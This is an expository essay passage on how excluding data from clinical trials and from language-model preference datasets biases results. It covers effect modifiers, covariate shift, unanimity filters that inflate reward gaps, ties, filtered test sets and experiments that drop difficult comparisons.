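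Still, sicker patients who satisfied the written rules did worse than the trials would have predicted. Orcutt and colleagues suspect that doctors tend to recruit patients who seem likely to do well. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues list other informal filters, such as the difficulty of getting consent from very ill people. In one study they cite, participants in an antidepressant trial scored higher than other patients on a measure of how much they liked new experiences, though no eligibility rule required this.

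In *Translating evidence into practice* (2020), Averitt, Weng and colleagues tested whether a trial's written criteria identify the kind of patients who take part in it. They chose four published trials and searched the records of a large New York hospital for patients with the relevant disease. They applied each trial's criteria and checked whether the remaining patients resembled the trial's participants more closely.

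Averitt and colleagues found that hospital patients who met a trial's published criteria often differed from the trial's participants. In a trial of two diabetes drugs, participants had lived with the disease for an average of 8.7 years. The hospital's patients averaged 4.0 years before the researchers applied the criteria and 3.3 years afterward. In a trial of blood pressure drugs, applying the criteria raised the share of patients aged 65 or over from 18% to 60%, close to the trial's 66%. But men made up 61% of the trial's participants, 32% of the hospital's patients and only 30% of those who met the criteria. The study used one hospital's records, which had gaps and some obvious errors, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere. Still, patients or prompts selected using published rules may differ a good deal from those that were really used. The same problem could arise when applying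 NVIDIA's reasons for skipping a task to a public collection of chats.

### Why exclusion matters in some trials and not in others

Excluding patients changes a trial's answer if the treatment works differently for them. A characteristic that changes the size of a treatment's effect is an effect modifier. For a group of patients $g$ in a randomized trial, the effect on the risk of death is

$$\Delta_g = P(\text{death} \mid \text{treated}, g) - P(\text{death} \mid \text{untreated}, g).$$

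Kidney function is an effect modifier if the treatment effect $\Delta_g$ differs between patients with healthy kidneys and patients with failing ones. If $\Delta_g$ is the same in both groups, the estimate from a trial that enrolls only one group also applies to the other.

A drug that helps the patients in a trial can harm those the trial excluded. Suppose a heart drug reduces the risk of death from 10% to 7%, but has a side effect that kills 0.5% of patients with healthy kidneys and 5% of patients with failing kidneys. Overall, the drug lowers the risk of death by 2.5 percentage points in the first group and raises it by 2 points in the second. A trial that enrolled only the first group would correctly measure the drug's effect on them, but a doctor who relied on that result to treat the second group would do harm. A milder version of this probably happened with spironolactone.

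Excluded patients often have worse outcomes because they are sicker, but the treatment may help them just as much as it helps participants. The AIDA trial compared two antibiotic regimens for severe drug-resistant infections, and its researchers took the unusual step of also following patients who were not in the trial. In *Excluded versus included patients in a randomized controlled trial*, Daitch, Paul and colleagues (2021) report that treatment failed in 82% of the 295 patients outside the trial and 75.5% of the 406 participants. After adjusting for differences such as age and the need for blood pressure support, they found no statistically significant link between being outside the trial and treatment failure. Neither regimen was significantly better than the other in either group.

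That is encouraging, but the study was too small to rule out a sizable difference. The adjusted odds of failure were 1.34 times as high for outsiders, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 2.20. AIDA also had few exclusion criteria, and 62% of the outsiders were left out because a patient, guardian or doctor refused, so the study is better evidence about refusal than about strict criteria.

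Whether something counts as an effect modifier also depends on how researchers measure the effect. A drug that extends everyone's survival by 20% has the same proportional effect on each patient, but it gives four extra months to someone who would have lived for 20 months and one extra month to someone who would have lived for five. This may explain part of the difference between Trial Pathfinder, which measured hazard ratios, and Orcutt and colleagues, who measured survival in months, but it doesn't explain all of it. In the KEYNOTE-189 emulation, median survival rose by about a fifth in the low-risk group, from 19.8 to 23.9 months, and by less than a tenth in the high-risk group, from 4.7 to 5.1.

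Excluded patients sometimes benefit as much as enrolled patients, or more. For CHAARTED, a prostate cancer trial, Orcutt and colleagues found a gain of 11.7 months among high-risk patients and none among low-risk patients. When a drug reduces everyone's risk of death by the same proportion, the patients at highest risk gain the most in absolute terms, and doctors who withhold it out of caution can deprive them of that gain. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues note that cardiologists call this the treatment-risk paradox. They also describe a study that concluded doctors could safely give the blood thinner enoxaparin to patients its trials would have excluded.

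An exclusion rate is therefore a poor guide to harm. Asthma trials could exclude 96% of patients and still produce results that hold for all of them, while a rule that excludes one patient in twenty could keep researchers from discovering a fatal side effect. Statisticians have formulas for applying a trial's result to a new population, but researchers can use them only if they know which characteristics are effect modifiers and have some data on patients with those characteristics. If a trial excludes everyone with failing kidneys, researchers can't learn from it that kidney function changes the treatment's effect.

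The most direct remedy is to include more kinds of patients from the start. SWOG, an American network for cancer trials, used unusually broad eligibility criteria in Pragmatica-Lung, a trial of a two-drug combination for advanced lung cancer. The trial reported results just over two years after opening. The combination did not significantly extend survival compared with standard treatment. Because the participants were highly representative, doctors have less reason to doubt that this result applies to their own patients.

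### From patients to prompts

Language researchers have already borrowed some of these ideas. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) treat a dataset as a study whose participants are the texts and the human annotators. The comparison fits annotation exclusion well because developers exclude both texts and annotators. They also point out that medical researchers begin by defining the population they want to learn about, while the makers of popular language benchmarks seldom do. Without a defined population, nobody can tell whether a model failed because an input was unlike its training data.

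Elangovan and colleagues insist on first checking internal validity, meaning whether a result is sound even for the sample studied. In their main example, they trained a model to find a certain type of relationship between proteins in research abstracts. On the official test set, 62.5% of the relationships it reported were real. When experts checked 30 of its most confident findings in other abstracts, only 6 were real. The researchers found signs that the model relied on superficial patterns, such as how far apart the protein names were. The same patterns were present in the test set, so differences in the new abstracts may not fully explain the drop. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation and not proof.

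The same caution applies to assistants. If an assistant gives a poor answer to "missd my pill ystrday do i tke 2 now", the exclusion of misspelled prompts may be the cause. But the reward model could also have learned to favor confident answers on every topic, and then adding misspelled prompts might not help. A fair test would compare the answer with the assistant's answer to the same question spelled correctly.

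Effect modification also has a counterpart in annotation, which occurs when the feature that got a prompt excluded changes which response is best. Bad spelling mostly doesn't change it. The person asking about the pill needs the same advice as someone who spells well, although a shorter and simpler answer might suit them better. The slur in the tenant's message doesn't change how to report a noisy neighbor, but the assistant does have to decide whether to comment on it. Ambiguity changes the best response completely. "Should I tell her?" calls for a clarifying question, and a model trained only on clear prompts would have little reason to learn when to ask one. By this reasoning, leaving out ambiguous prompts should do more damage than leaving out misspelled ones, provided the model can read the misspellings.

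However, the main result of a trial is an average effect, while a reward model scores each response separately. Researchers can look at subgroups in a trial, but Orcutt and colleagues note that these usually have too few patients for firm conclusions. Unlike a trial, a reward model can also apply what it learned from one kind of prompt to another, as the HelpSteer2 model apparently did with code.

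Assistants can also draw on what they learned from ordinary text before any annotator compared two responses, much as doctors draw on background knowledge. A doctor who knows that spironolactone makes the body retain potassium can predict trouble for a patient with failing kidneys, even if no trial has tested it. In both cases, the harm from exclusion depends on how much they can work out from other sources. A developer usually can't list what the model learned from those sources, whereas a doctor can look up how a drug works.

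Exclusion may be worse for assistants in another respect. Leaving kidney patients out of RALES limited what doctors knew about spironolactone but didn't change what the drug does in the body, whereas leaving a kind of prompt out of preference data can change how the assistant behaves as well as limit what the developer knows. Assistants also have no equivalent of the prescribing doctor, who can read the trial's criteria, test a patient's kidneys and decide against the drug, even if many did not do so after RALES. Someone who asks an assistant about a missed pill can't find out whether the preference data included any medical questions, and the assistant will usually answer either way.

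But the gap is much easier to investigate in an assistant than in a drug. It would be unethical to give spironolactone to people with failing kidneys to see what happens, but researchers can test an assistant on a thousand misspelled questions cheaply and without harming anyone. Developers can also run experiments on exclusion itself by changing the training data and retraining the model.

They would need to know what they had excluded, which is easier in medicine because many journals require authors to follow CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomized trials. It asks for the eligibility criteria and a participant flow diagram, which shows how many people the researchers assessed, excluded (with reasons), assigned to each treatment, and lost before the final analysis. Reporting is still uneven. Kennedy-Martin and colleagues found complaints of incomplete reporting in several of the studies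 they reviewed, and Averitt and colleagues' results suggest that even complete criteria don't fully describe who took part.

Preference datasets rarely come with anything similar. A flow diagram for HelpSteer2 would be missing the number of tasks that annotators skipped. To provide such numbers, a developer would only need to record a reason each time an annotator skips a task or a filter removes a prompt. Publishing the totals would not expose any user's messages.

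## When excluding data changes what a model learns

A flow diagram would show how many prompts a developer excluded, but not how much the exclusions changed the model. Since the 1970s, statisticians have worked out how the effect of missing data depends on why it is missing.

Let $x$ be a prompt with two candidate responses, A and B. Let $y$ be an annotator's judgment of which response is better, and let $S$ equal 1 if the developer keeps the example and 0 otherwise. The developer wants the reward model to learn $P(y \mid x)$, the share of people who would choose each response. When trained on only the kept examples, the model learns $P(y \mid x, S=1)$, the share of kept judgments that favor each response.

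*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that removed the data. Three categories grew out of this work, and *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) applied them to machine learning. Data is missing completely at random if $S$ depends on neither $x$ nor $y$. It is missing at random if $S$ depends on $x$ but not on $y$ once $x$ is fixed, and missing not at random if $S$ still depends on $y$ for a fixed $x$. Data removed by a spelling filter is missing at random because the filter uses only the prompt, while data removed by a disagreement filter is missing not at random because that filter uses the judgments.

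### Filters that look only at the input

If $S$ depends only on $x$, then $P(y \mid x, S=1) = P(y \mid x)$. For any given input, the surviving judgments are a fair sample of what people think. Only the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. The density ratio measures the change by dividing how common an input is in the target population by how common it is in the annotated population:

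$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x \mid S=1)} = \frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=1 \mid x)}.$$

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. Suppose users send 75 clear prompts and 25 ambiguous ones, and a filter keeps all the clear prompts but only 5 of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous prompts make up 25% of the target population and 6.25% of the annotated population, so their density ratio is 4. The second form also gives 4, because the filter keeps 80% of all prompts and 20% of ambiguous ones. The ratio for clear prompts is 0.8.

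Suppose that 90% of people prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question when the prompt is clear, but only 30% do when it is ambiguous. A model flexible enough to tell the two kinds of prompt apart can learn both figures from the filtered data. It has a fifth as many ambiguous examples to learn from, so its estimate for them is less precise, but the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

A more limited model might give direct answers the same advantage on every prompt, so it can learn only a single figure. That figure is about 86% on the filtered data and 75% in the target population. Weighting each example by its density ratio brings the model back to 75%, which is still far too high for ambiguous prompts. Weighting gives a limited model the best compromise for the real mix of prompts, but it can't teach the model a distinction it can't represent.

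The classic result is from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which shows that weighting by the density ratio is best in large samples if no setting of the model's parameters matches the truth. If some setting does match, unweighted training is best. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between the two.

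Zadrozny tested how several methods cope with this kind of selection. In one simulation, logistic regression, which uses the same $\sigma$ function as the Bradley–Terry formula, was used to recover a curve from 1,000 points. Removing most of the points at one end left the fitted curve unchanged. In a test on the Adult benchmark dataset, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. As the training set grew, the skewed selection harmed logistic regression less and less. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats a person's characteristics as unrelated to one another, made more errors as the skewed data increased.

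A more recent theorem makes the case for leaving the data unweighted even stronger. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that if the model can match the truth, no method beats ordinary training by more than a constant factor. The excess error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

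apart from a logarithmic factor. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the matrices $I_S$ and $I_T$ measure how much an example from the annotated and target populations reveals about the model's parameters. If the populations are the same, the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is just the number of parameters. It grows when target inputs depend heavily on parameters about which the annotated inputs reveal little.

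Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to come close to meeting the theorem's condition. But the theorem also assumes that the training data has a single best fit and that there are enough examples for the number of parameters. The HelpSteer2 reward model had 70 billion parameters and about 10,000 training pairs. Many different parameter settings would fit the common prompts equally well but give different scores on the rare ones. The theorem is a reason to expect little harm from a mild filter on a large dataset, but it doesn't guarantee this for actual reward models.

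Zadrozny also points out that $x$ has to include everything that affects selection. An automatic profanity filter meets this condition because it reads only the text. But an annotator may skip the tenant's message because the slur is upsetting, and those who label it may be more willing to overlook the slur. Their verdicts on that prompt would then be unrepresentative, even though the written rule mentions only the prompt's content.

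### Kinds of input with no examples left

Positivity is the condition that every kind of input in the target population had some chance of being annotated:

$$P(S=1 \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the target population.}$$

If annotators apply the medical rule in *HelpSteer3-Preference* without exception, the pill question has no chance of being selected, which violates positivity. The density ratio then has zero in its denominator. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) proves, assuming positivity, that weighting by the exact ratio makes the average error on the selected data equal, in expectation, to the error in the full population. Weighting only changes how much each selected example counts, so it can't correct for a kind of input that has no examples.

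Medical statisticians face the same limit, as with the kidney patients whom RALES excluded. Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022) write in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* that researchers can apply a trial's result to a target population only if the trial covers that population's full range of every effect modifier, such as body mass index.

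Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, divide the target population into three groups. The study has no comparable participants for people in the unrepresented group, very few for those in the underrepresented group and enough for those in the well-represented group. The average effect in the whole population is

$$\tau = p_1\tau_1 + p_2\tau_2 + p_3\tau_3,$$

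where each $p$ is a group's share of the population and each $\tau$ is the effect within it. The study data can't identify $\tau_1$, the effect in the unrepresented group, without further assumptions. The effect in the underrepresented group is identifiable in principle, but the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the chance of selection approaches zero.

The same decomposition shows the limits of what a developer can know about a reward model's accuracy. Suppose the model picks the response people prefer in 80% of comparisons of the kinds it was tested on, but it was never tested on medical comparisons, which make up 10% of real comparisons. Its overall accuracy is then between 72%, if it gets every medical comparison wrong, and 82%, if it gets them all right. This range is narrow because medical comparisons are a small share of the total. On medical comparisons alone, the model's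 accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends calculating such ranges, an approach known as partial identification, as one way to reason about preference data when the usual assumptions fail.

A model has to extrapolate to the kind of input missing from its training data, and it can succeed. The proof by Ge and colleagues places no upper limit on the density ratio, because a model of the right form can apply what it learns in one region to another. The curve in Zadrozny's simulation is determined by two numbers, so points on the right are enough to estimate the left side. If people judge medical answers by the same standards as cooking answers, a reward model trained on cooking may also do well on medicine. But if people prefer confident answers about roasting a chicken and cautious ones about drug doses, a reward model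 trained only on cooking could learn to reward confidence in general, and its training data would contain no counterexamples.

Positivity also depends on how finely one sorts the inputs. Almost every long prompt is unique, so a developer can only ask whether the data contains prompts of the same kind. Only distinctions that change which response is better matter, like effect modifiers in a trial. For example, a dataset might include misspelled questions about cooking and well-spelled questions about medicine but no misspelled questions about medicine. This is a gap only if the effect of spelling on the best answer depends on the subject. Elangovan and colleagues note that there is no agreed formal test of whether a text belongs to the distribution a model was trained on, and that one could describe almost any text as falling outside it.

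A finite dataset may contain no examples of a kind of input, even if that kind had some chance of being annotated. If one in 10,000 annotated prompts is of a certain kind, a random set of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of including none. A rare subject that the rules allow can therefore be missing from the dataset, just like one they forbid.

A rule much like positivity applies to what an assistant learns from ordinary text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies coverage, meaning how likely a language model is to produce good responses, before developers train it on rewards. According to the paper, there is little hope of coverage for a task unless the original training text covers that task reasonably well. But text that covers missed pills doesn't replace the missing comparisons, because the reward model still has to pick out the good answer.

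### Filters that look at the judgment

A disagreement filter can introduce bias without completely removing any kind of input, and a larger dataset doesn't reduce that bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and a developer asks three randomly chosen annotators and keeps the item only if all three agree. The correct reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is the logarithm of the odds in the whole population, $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

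All three choose A with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and all three choose B with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$. The filter therefore keeps 28% of such items, and A wins $0.216/0.28 = 77\%$ of them. A reward model that exactly fits these verdicts learns a gap of $\log(0.216/0.064) = 1.22$, three times the correct value.

The factor of three comes from the number of annotators. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the true gap is $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $n$ independent annotators, the odds of A among unanimous verdicts are $p^n$ to $(1-p)^n$, so the learned gap is

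$$\log\frac{p^n}{(1-p)^n} = n\log\frac{p}{1-p} = n\Delta.$$

Requiring $n$ annotators to agree multiplies every reward gap by $n$. This holds whether annotators disagree because their values differ or because their answers are partly random, as long as their verdicts are independent.

Majority voting discards no items, but it also inflates the gap, though by less. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) showed in *How many labelers do you have?* that with normally distributed inputs, the inflation grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. The table shows the exact figures for a 60% to 40% preference.

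| Training data | Items kept | Labels that favor A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual verdict | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority verdict of three annotators | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Unanimous verdicts of three annotators | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Unanimous verdicts of five annotators | 8.8% | 88% | 2.03 |

The inflation may sound worse than it is. If every gap triples, the model still ranks all responses in the same order, and for a prompt like "Should I tell her?", on which people split evenly, the correct gap of zero stays at zero. The inflation matters when developers use the size of the gap, as they do in the last stage of training. For DPO, the ideal result is

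$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi^*$ gives the trained assistant's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of its starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% preference makes A about 58 times as likely relative to B as it was before training. After the unanimity filter, the same preference makes it about 190,000 times as likely. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, but the filter pushes an assistant toward treating a mild preference as a near certainty.

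A developer could cancel the effect by raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3. Developers usually choose $\beta$ by trying several values, so some may already have compensated without knowing it. Raising $\beta$ works only if the inflation is the same everywhere. If some items had three annotators and others had five, or if the developer adds this reward to a safety score trained on unfiltered data, no single value of $\beta$ will correct every case.

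The filter also changes the mix of inputs, because it keeps 25% of items on which people split evenly and 73% of those with a 90% majority. This can reverse the preference a model learns if it can't tell the relevant prompts apart. Suppose that for 85% of prompts, 40% of people prefer the longer of two responses, and that for the other 15%, everyone does. Overall, 49% of judgments favor the longer response. The filter keeps all of the unanimous prompts but only 28% of the rest, so the longer response wins on 53% of the items that remain. A model that can't tell the two groups of prompts apart would learn to prefer longer responses, although slightly more of the original judgments favor shorter ones.

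A developer can avoid inflating the gaps by using a program to predict disagreement from the prompt and both responses, then removing the items on which it predicts people will disagree. Selection then depends only on $x$, so the remaining verdicts are fair even if the predictions are poor. The dataset would have fewer disputed prompts, but as long as some of them remained, more data could compensate.

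Excluding annotators is another way of selecting data based on the judgments people gave. Unlike a unanimity rule, it can reverse the majority on a given input, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer A and 45 prefer B. If the developer removes 20 annotators who often disagree with the others, and all 20 prefer A here, B wins 45 to 35. The new result is better only if those 20 were careless, rather than consistent in holding a different view.

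Developers have a good reason to combine verdicts despite these distortions. Cheng and colleagues found that if a model's assumptions about the annotators are correct, it learns faster from every individual verdict and is better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely match how often people choose each response. If those assumptions are wrong, perhaps because annotators differ in reliability, adding annotators may stop improving the model's accuracy, whereas a model trained on majority verdicts keeps improving. They advise releasing the individual verdicts, since a developer can combine them later but can't recover them from a majority label.

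### Ties

Dropping ties also selects data based on the judgment, but whether this biases the result depends on why people declare ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two old statistical models. In the Rao–Kupper model, people declare a tie when the difference in quality is too small for them to notice. In the Davidson model, the odds of A beating B are the same whether or not people have the option of a tie.

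In this example, the true gap is again 0.41 and evenly matched responses tie half the time. If Davidson's model is right, dropping the ties still gives a gap of 0.41, and the only harm is the lost data. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, A wins 33% of comparisons, B wins 18% and the rest are ties. Dropping the ties then leaves A with 65% of the wins and a learned gap of 0.61.

Forcing annotators to choose has the opposite effect in the Rao–Kupper model. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that people who see no difference pick at random, and prove that the learned gap is then too small. In the example, it falls from 0.41 to 0.31. In one possible tie they identify, from an Anthropic dataset, a user wants help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. A random choice between them carries no information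 about quality, but it pulls the learned gap toward zero.

Dropping ties may therefore produce gaps that are too large, while forcing choices may produce gaps that are too small. Both papers propose training on ties as a separate outcome. In the version by Chen and colleagues, a tied pair pushes the two rewards toward each other, and dropping the pair removes that constraint. Training on ties depends on modeling them correctly, and the ties in *HelpSteer3-Preference* include pairs on which annotators had slight but opposite preferences.

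### Correcting for selection on the judgment

Economists met this problem when people selected themselves into the data. In the standard example, an economist wants to know what wages people could earn but sees wages only for people who have jobs. Someone with poor prospects who has a job nonetheless has probably had an unusually good offer, so that wage is a misleading guide to what similar people without jobs would earn. James Heckman showed in 1979 how to correct for this in a linear model. The average wage among people with jobs is

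$$E[y \mid x, S=1] = \alpha + \beta x + c\,\lambda(x),$$

where $\beta$ is now the true effect of $x$, and $\lambda(x)$ is larger for people who were less likely to be selected. The number $c$ measures how strongly the unobserved influences on selection and wages go together. Leaving out the last term attributes its effect to $x$. Heckman estimated each person's chance of selection and added the term back.

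In practice the method works best with a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Zadrozny writes that without one there is no hope of learning the right relationship from a sample selected on both $x$ and $y$. In annotation, the number of annotators could be such a variable if the developer assigned it at random. Five people are less likely to be unanimous than three, but adding two annotators doesn't make either response better. If the learned gaps were larger for items with five annotators, the developer would know the filter had caused the difference.

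A developer with a disagreement filter usually has a much simpler remedy, because it already has the judgments it left out. It can train on all the judgments, or divide the learned gaps by $n$ if the filter required unanimity and the verdicts were independent. Skipped prompts are harder to correct for because nobody recorded a judgment. The US National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) stresses that every conclusion from incomplete data rests on assumptions about the missing values that the data can't test. A developer can replace some of these assumptions with data by asking annotators to judge a random sample of the prompts they would normally skip. Outsiders with only the released dataset have to rely on assumptions.

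### Why a filtered test set hides the gap

Developers often filter their data and then set aside a random part of it as a test set. The test then measures the model's performance only on inputs with $S=1$. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of the kinds of comparison the filter keeps and 60% of the kinds it removes, and the removed kinds make up a fifth of real use. Its accuracy in real use is 84%, but the filtered test will show 90%. A larger test set will make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 84%.

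Zadrozny argues that correcting for skewed sampling matters more in testing than in training. A flexible model may learn the right preferences from a skewed sample, but an average over that sample is generally wrong even if the model is perfect. Zadrozny showed this with charity donation records. Higher-income people tended to give more, and the experiment selected them with a 90% probability, compared with 30% for lower-income people. Across 1,000 random draws, the average donation in the selected records was consistently too high. Weighting the records using the known selection probabilities removed the error, but this would not have worked if poorer donors could never have been selected.

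A test set that excludes disagreement can even favor the worse model. On the earlier items, where 60% of people prefer A, a reward model trained on every verdict correctly predicts that A will win 60% of the time, while one trained on unanimous verdicts predicts 77%. Both rank A above B, so both are 77% accurate on a test set of unanimous verdicts and 60% accurate on the choices of individual people. Filtering the test set adds 17 points to their measured accuracy without improving either model.

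Their predictions also look different on the two tests. A wins 77% of the time on the unanimous items, so the overconfident model, which was trained on filtered data, seems perfectly calibrated there and the correct model seems too cautious. The overconfident model also has the better (lower) log loss, the penalty that reward models minimize in training, at 0.54 compared with 0.60 for the correct model. On unfiltered verdicts the order reverses, with 0.75 for the overconfident model and 0.67 for the correct one, so a developer who chose between them using the filtered test would pick the wrong model.

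To see the difference, the developer has to draw the test sample before filtering and keep each annotator's judgment separate. Some items will then have no answer that everyone accepts as right. If a question divides people 60 to 40, even the best possible model will agree with individual annotators only 60% of the time.

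## Experiments that drop disputed or difficult comparisons

Annotators disagree about a large share of ordinary comparisons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several judgments of each pair of responses. They used HelpSteer2, including the disputed samples that NVIDIA had left out of the public release, and MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. This was true of 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

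### What disputed comparisons contain

Three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, one user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and annotators disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Other causes included formatting, technical level and taste in creative writing.

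Underspecified prompts contributed to disagreement in 20% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 22% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, one user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a powerful server, while the other displayed a PostgreSQL command prompt and waited for input, and both are sensible readings of the request. Errors in the responses contributed to another 14% and 24%, respectively, since one annotator may miss a mistake that another notices.

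These shares are rough because the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately. Still, they suggest that a disagreement filter mostly removes comparisons between responses that differ in style. The prompt about necklaces is ordinary, and a dataset that loses it will still have many like it. Losing the underspecified prompts is the greater danger. Multiplying the shares together puts these prompts at about 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 8% of all MultiPref pairs.

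### Reward models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs, including the diverging ones. When annotators agreed on the better response, a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was still 1.34. An assistant trained with this reward model would be rewarded almost as much for pleasing one side of a dispute as for giving a response that everyone preferred.

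Keeping the disputed data by training on every annotator's verdict, instead of one combined label, made the models less decisive overall but no better at recognizing disputes. The researchers measured recognition of disputes with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.46 with combined labels and 0.44 with individual ones. Part of the problem is that a score gap of zero is correct both when everyone finds two responses equally good and when people are evenly split between them.

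Their alternative, a distributional reward model, predicts a range of rewards for each response. It gives response $A$ a mean $\mu_A$, for how much people like it on average, and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$, for how much they differ. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big),$$

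where $\rho$ allows for the fact that people judge similar responses similarly. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match those among the annotators.

Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, with 40% preferring each response. An ordinary reward model would assign both pairs a reward gap of zero.

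On MultiPref, this model reached an AUROC of 0.62, which is 0.16 higher than the Bradley–Terry model with combined labels. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.49 or less for the ordinary models. The first version was as good as the ordinary models at picking the response that annotators preferred, while the second was slightly worse.

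An AUROC of 0.65 is still low. A developer who used these predictions to remove disputed pairs would also remove many pairs that annotators agreed on, and would miss many disputed ones. It would be safer to use the predictions to decide which pairs need more annotators.

General-purpose language models could predict annotator disagreement without special training, but they may do worst on highly disputed items, which matter most here. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate what share of annotators would choose each label, using HelpSteer2 and datasets on hate speech and emotion. They compared reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the human split in 62% of comparisons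 on randomly selected items, but in only 18% on items selected for high disagreement. Newer models may do better, but tests on mostly undisputed items could easily miss this weakness.

### The case for dropping difficult examples

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest experimental support for exclusion. Its method, Selective DPO, trains an assistant on only the easier part of a preference dataset. To measure difficulty, the researchers split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three splits, training six models in total, so every pair had three scores from models that had not trained on it. A pair is difficult if its average loss is high, which happens when these models favor the response labeled as worse.

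Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 16 points for a Mistral model and 10 points for a Llama model. In this test, an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is how often the model wins. The table compares training on all pairs with training on the easiest half. GSM8K tests grade-school math and is scored by the percentage of correct answers.

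| Test | Mistral 7B, all pairs | Mistral 7B, easiest half | Llama 3 8B, all pairs | Llama 3 8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

Some of the AlpacaEval gain comes from longer responses, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge, but most of it remains after adjusting for length. They took the win rates for ordinary DPO from another team's paper, so differences in training could also have contributed to the gain. However, in their own runs on four models, with the same learning rate for both methods, adding the difficult pairs also made the results worse.

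Bad labels don't seem to be the main reason performance dropped. It still dropped when the team reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the drop, and neither did mixing random examples into the easy-to-difficult order.

The researchers think difficult pairs hurt small models because they exceed what those models can learn. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the smaller dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If the trend continues, the largest assistants should be able to use nearly all of their data, though three small models are weak evidence for that. The trend also suggests that a pair that hurts a small model may help a larger one, which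 is a reason not to remove difficult pairs from public datasets.

The difficult pairs that Gao and colleagues print are mixed. Those near the point where performance began to fall include requests to add two very large numbers and to translate Japanese into Filipino. Among the most difficult pairs, some labels look plainly wrong. One user asked for punctuation in a short phrase, and the response labeled as better adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the other just punctuates the phrase. A minority preference could also have a high loss, since a high loss only shows that a label conflicts with patterns in the rest of the data.

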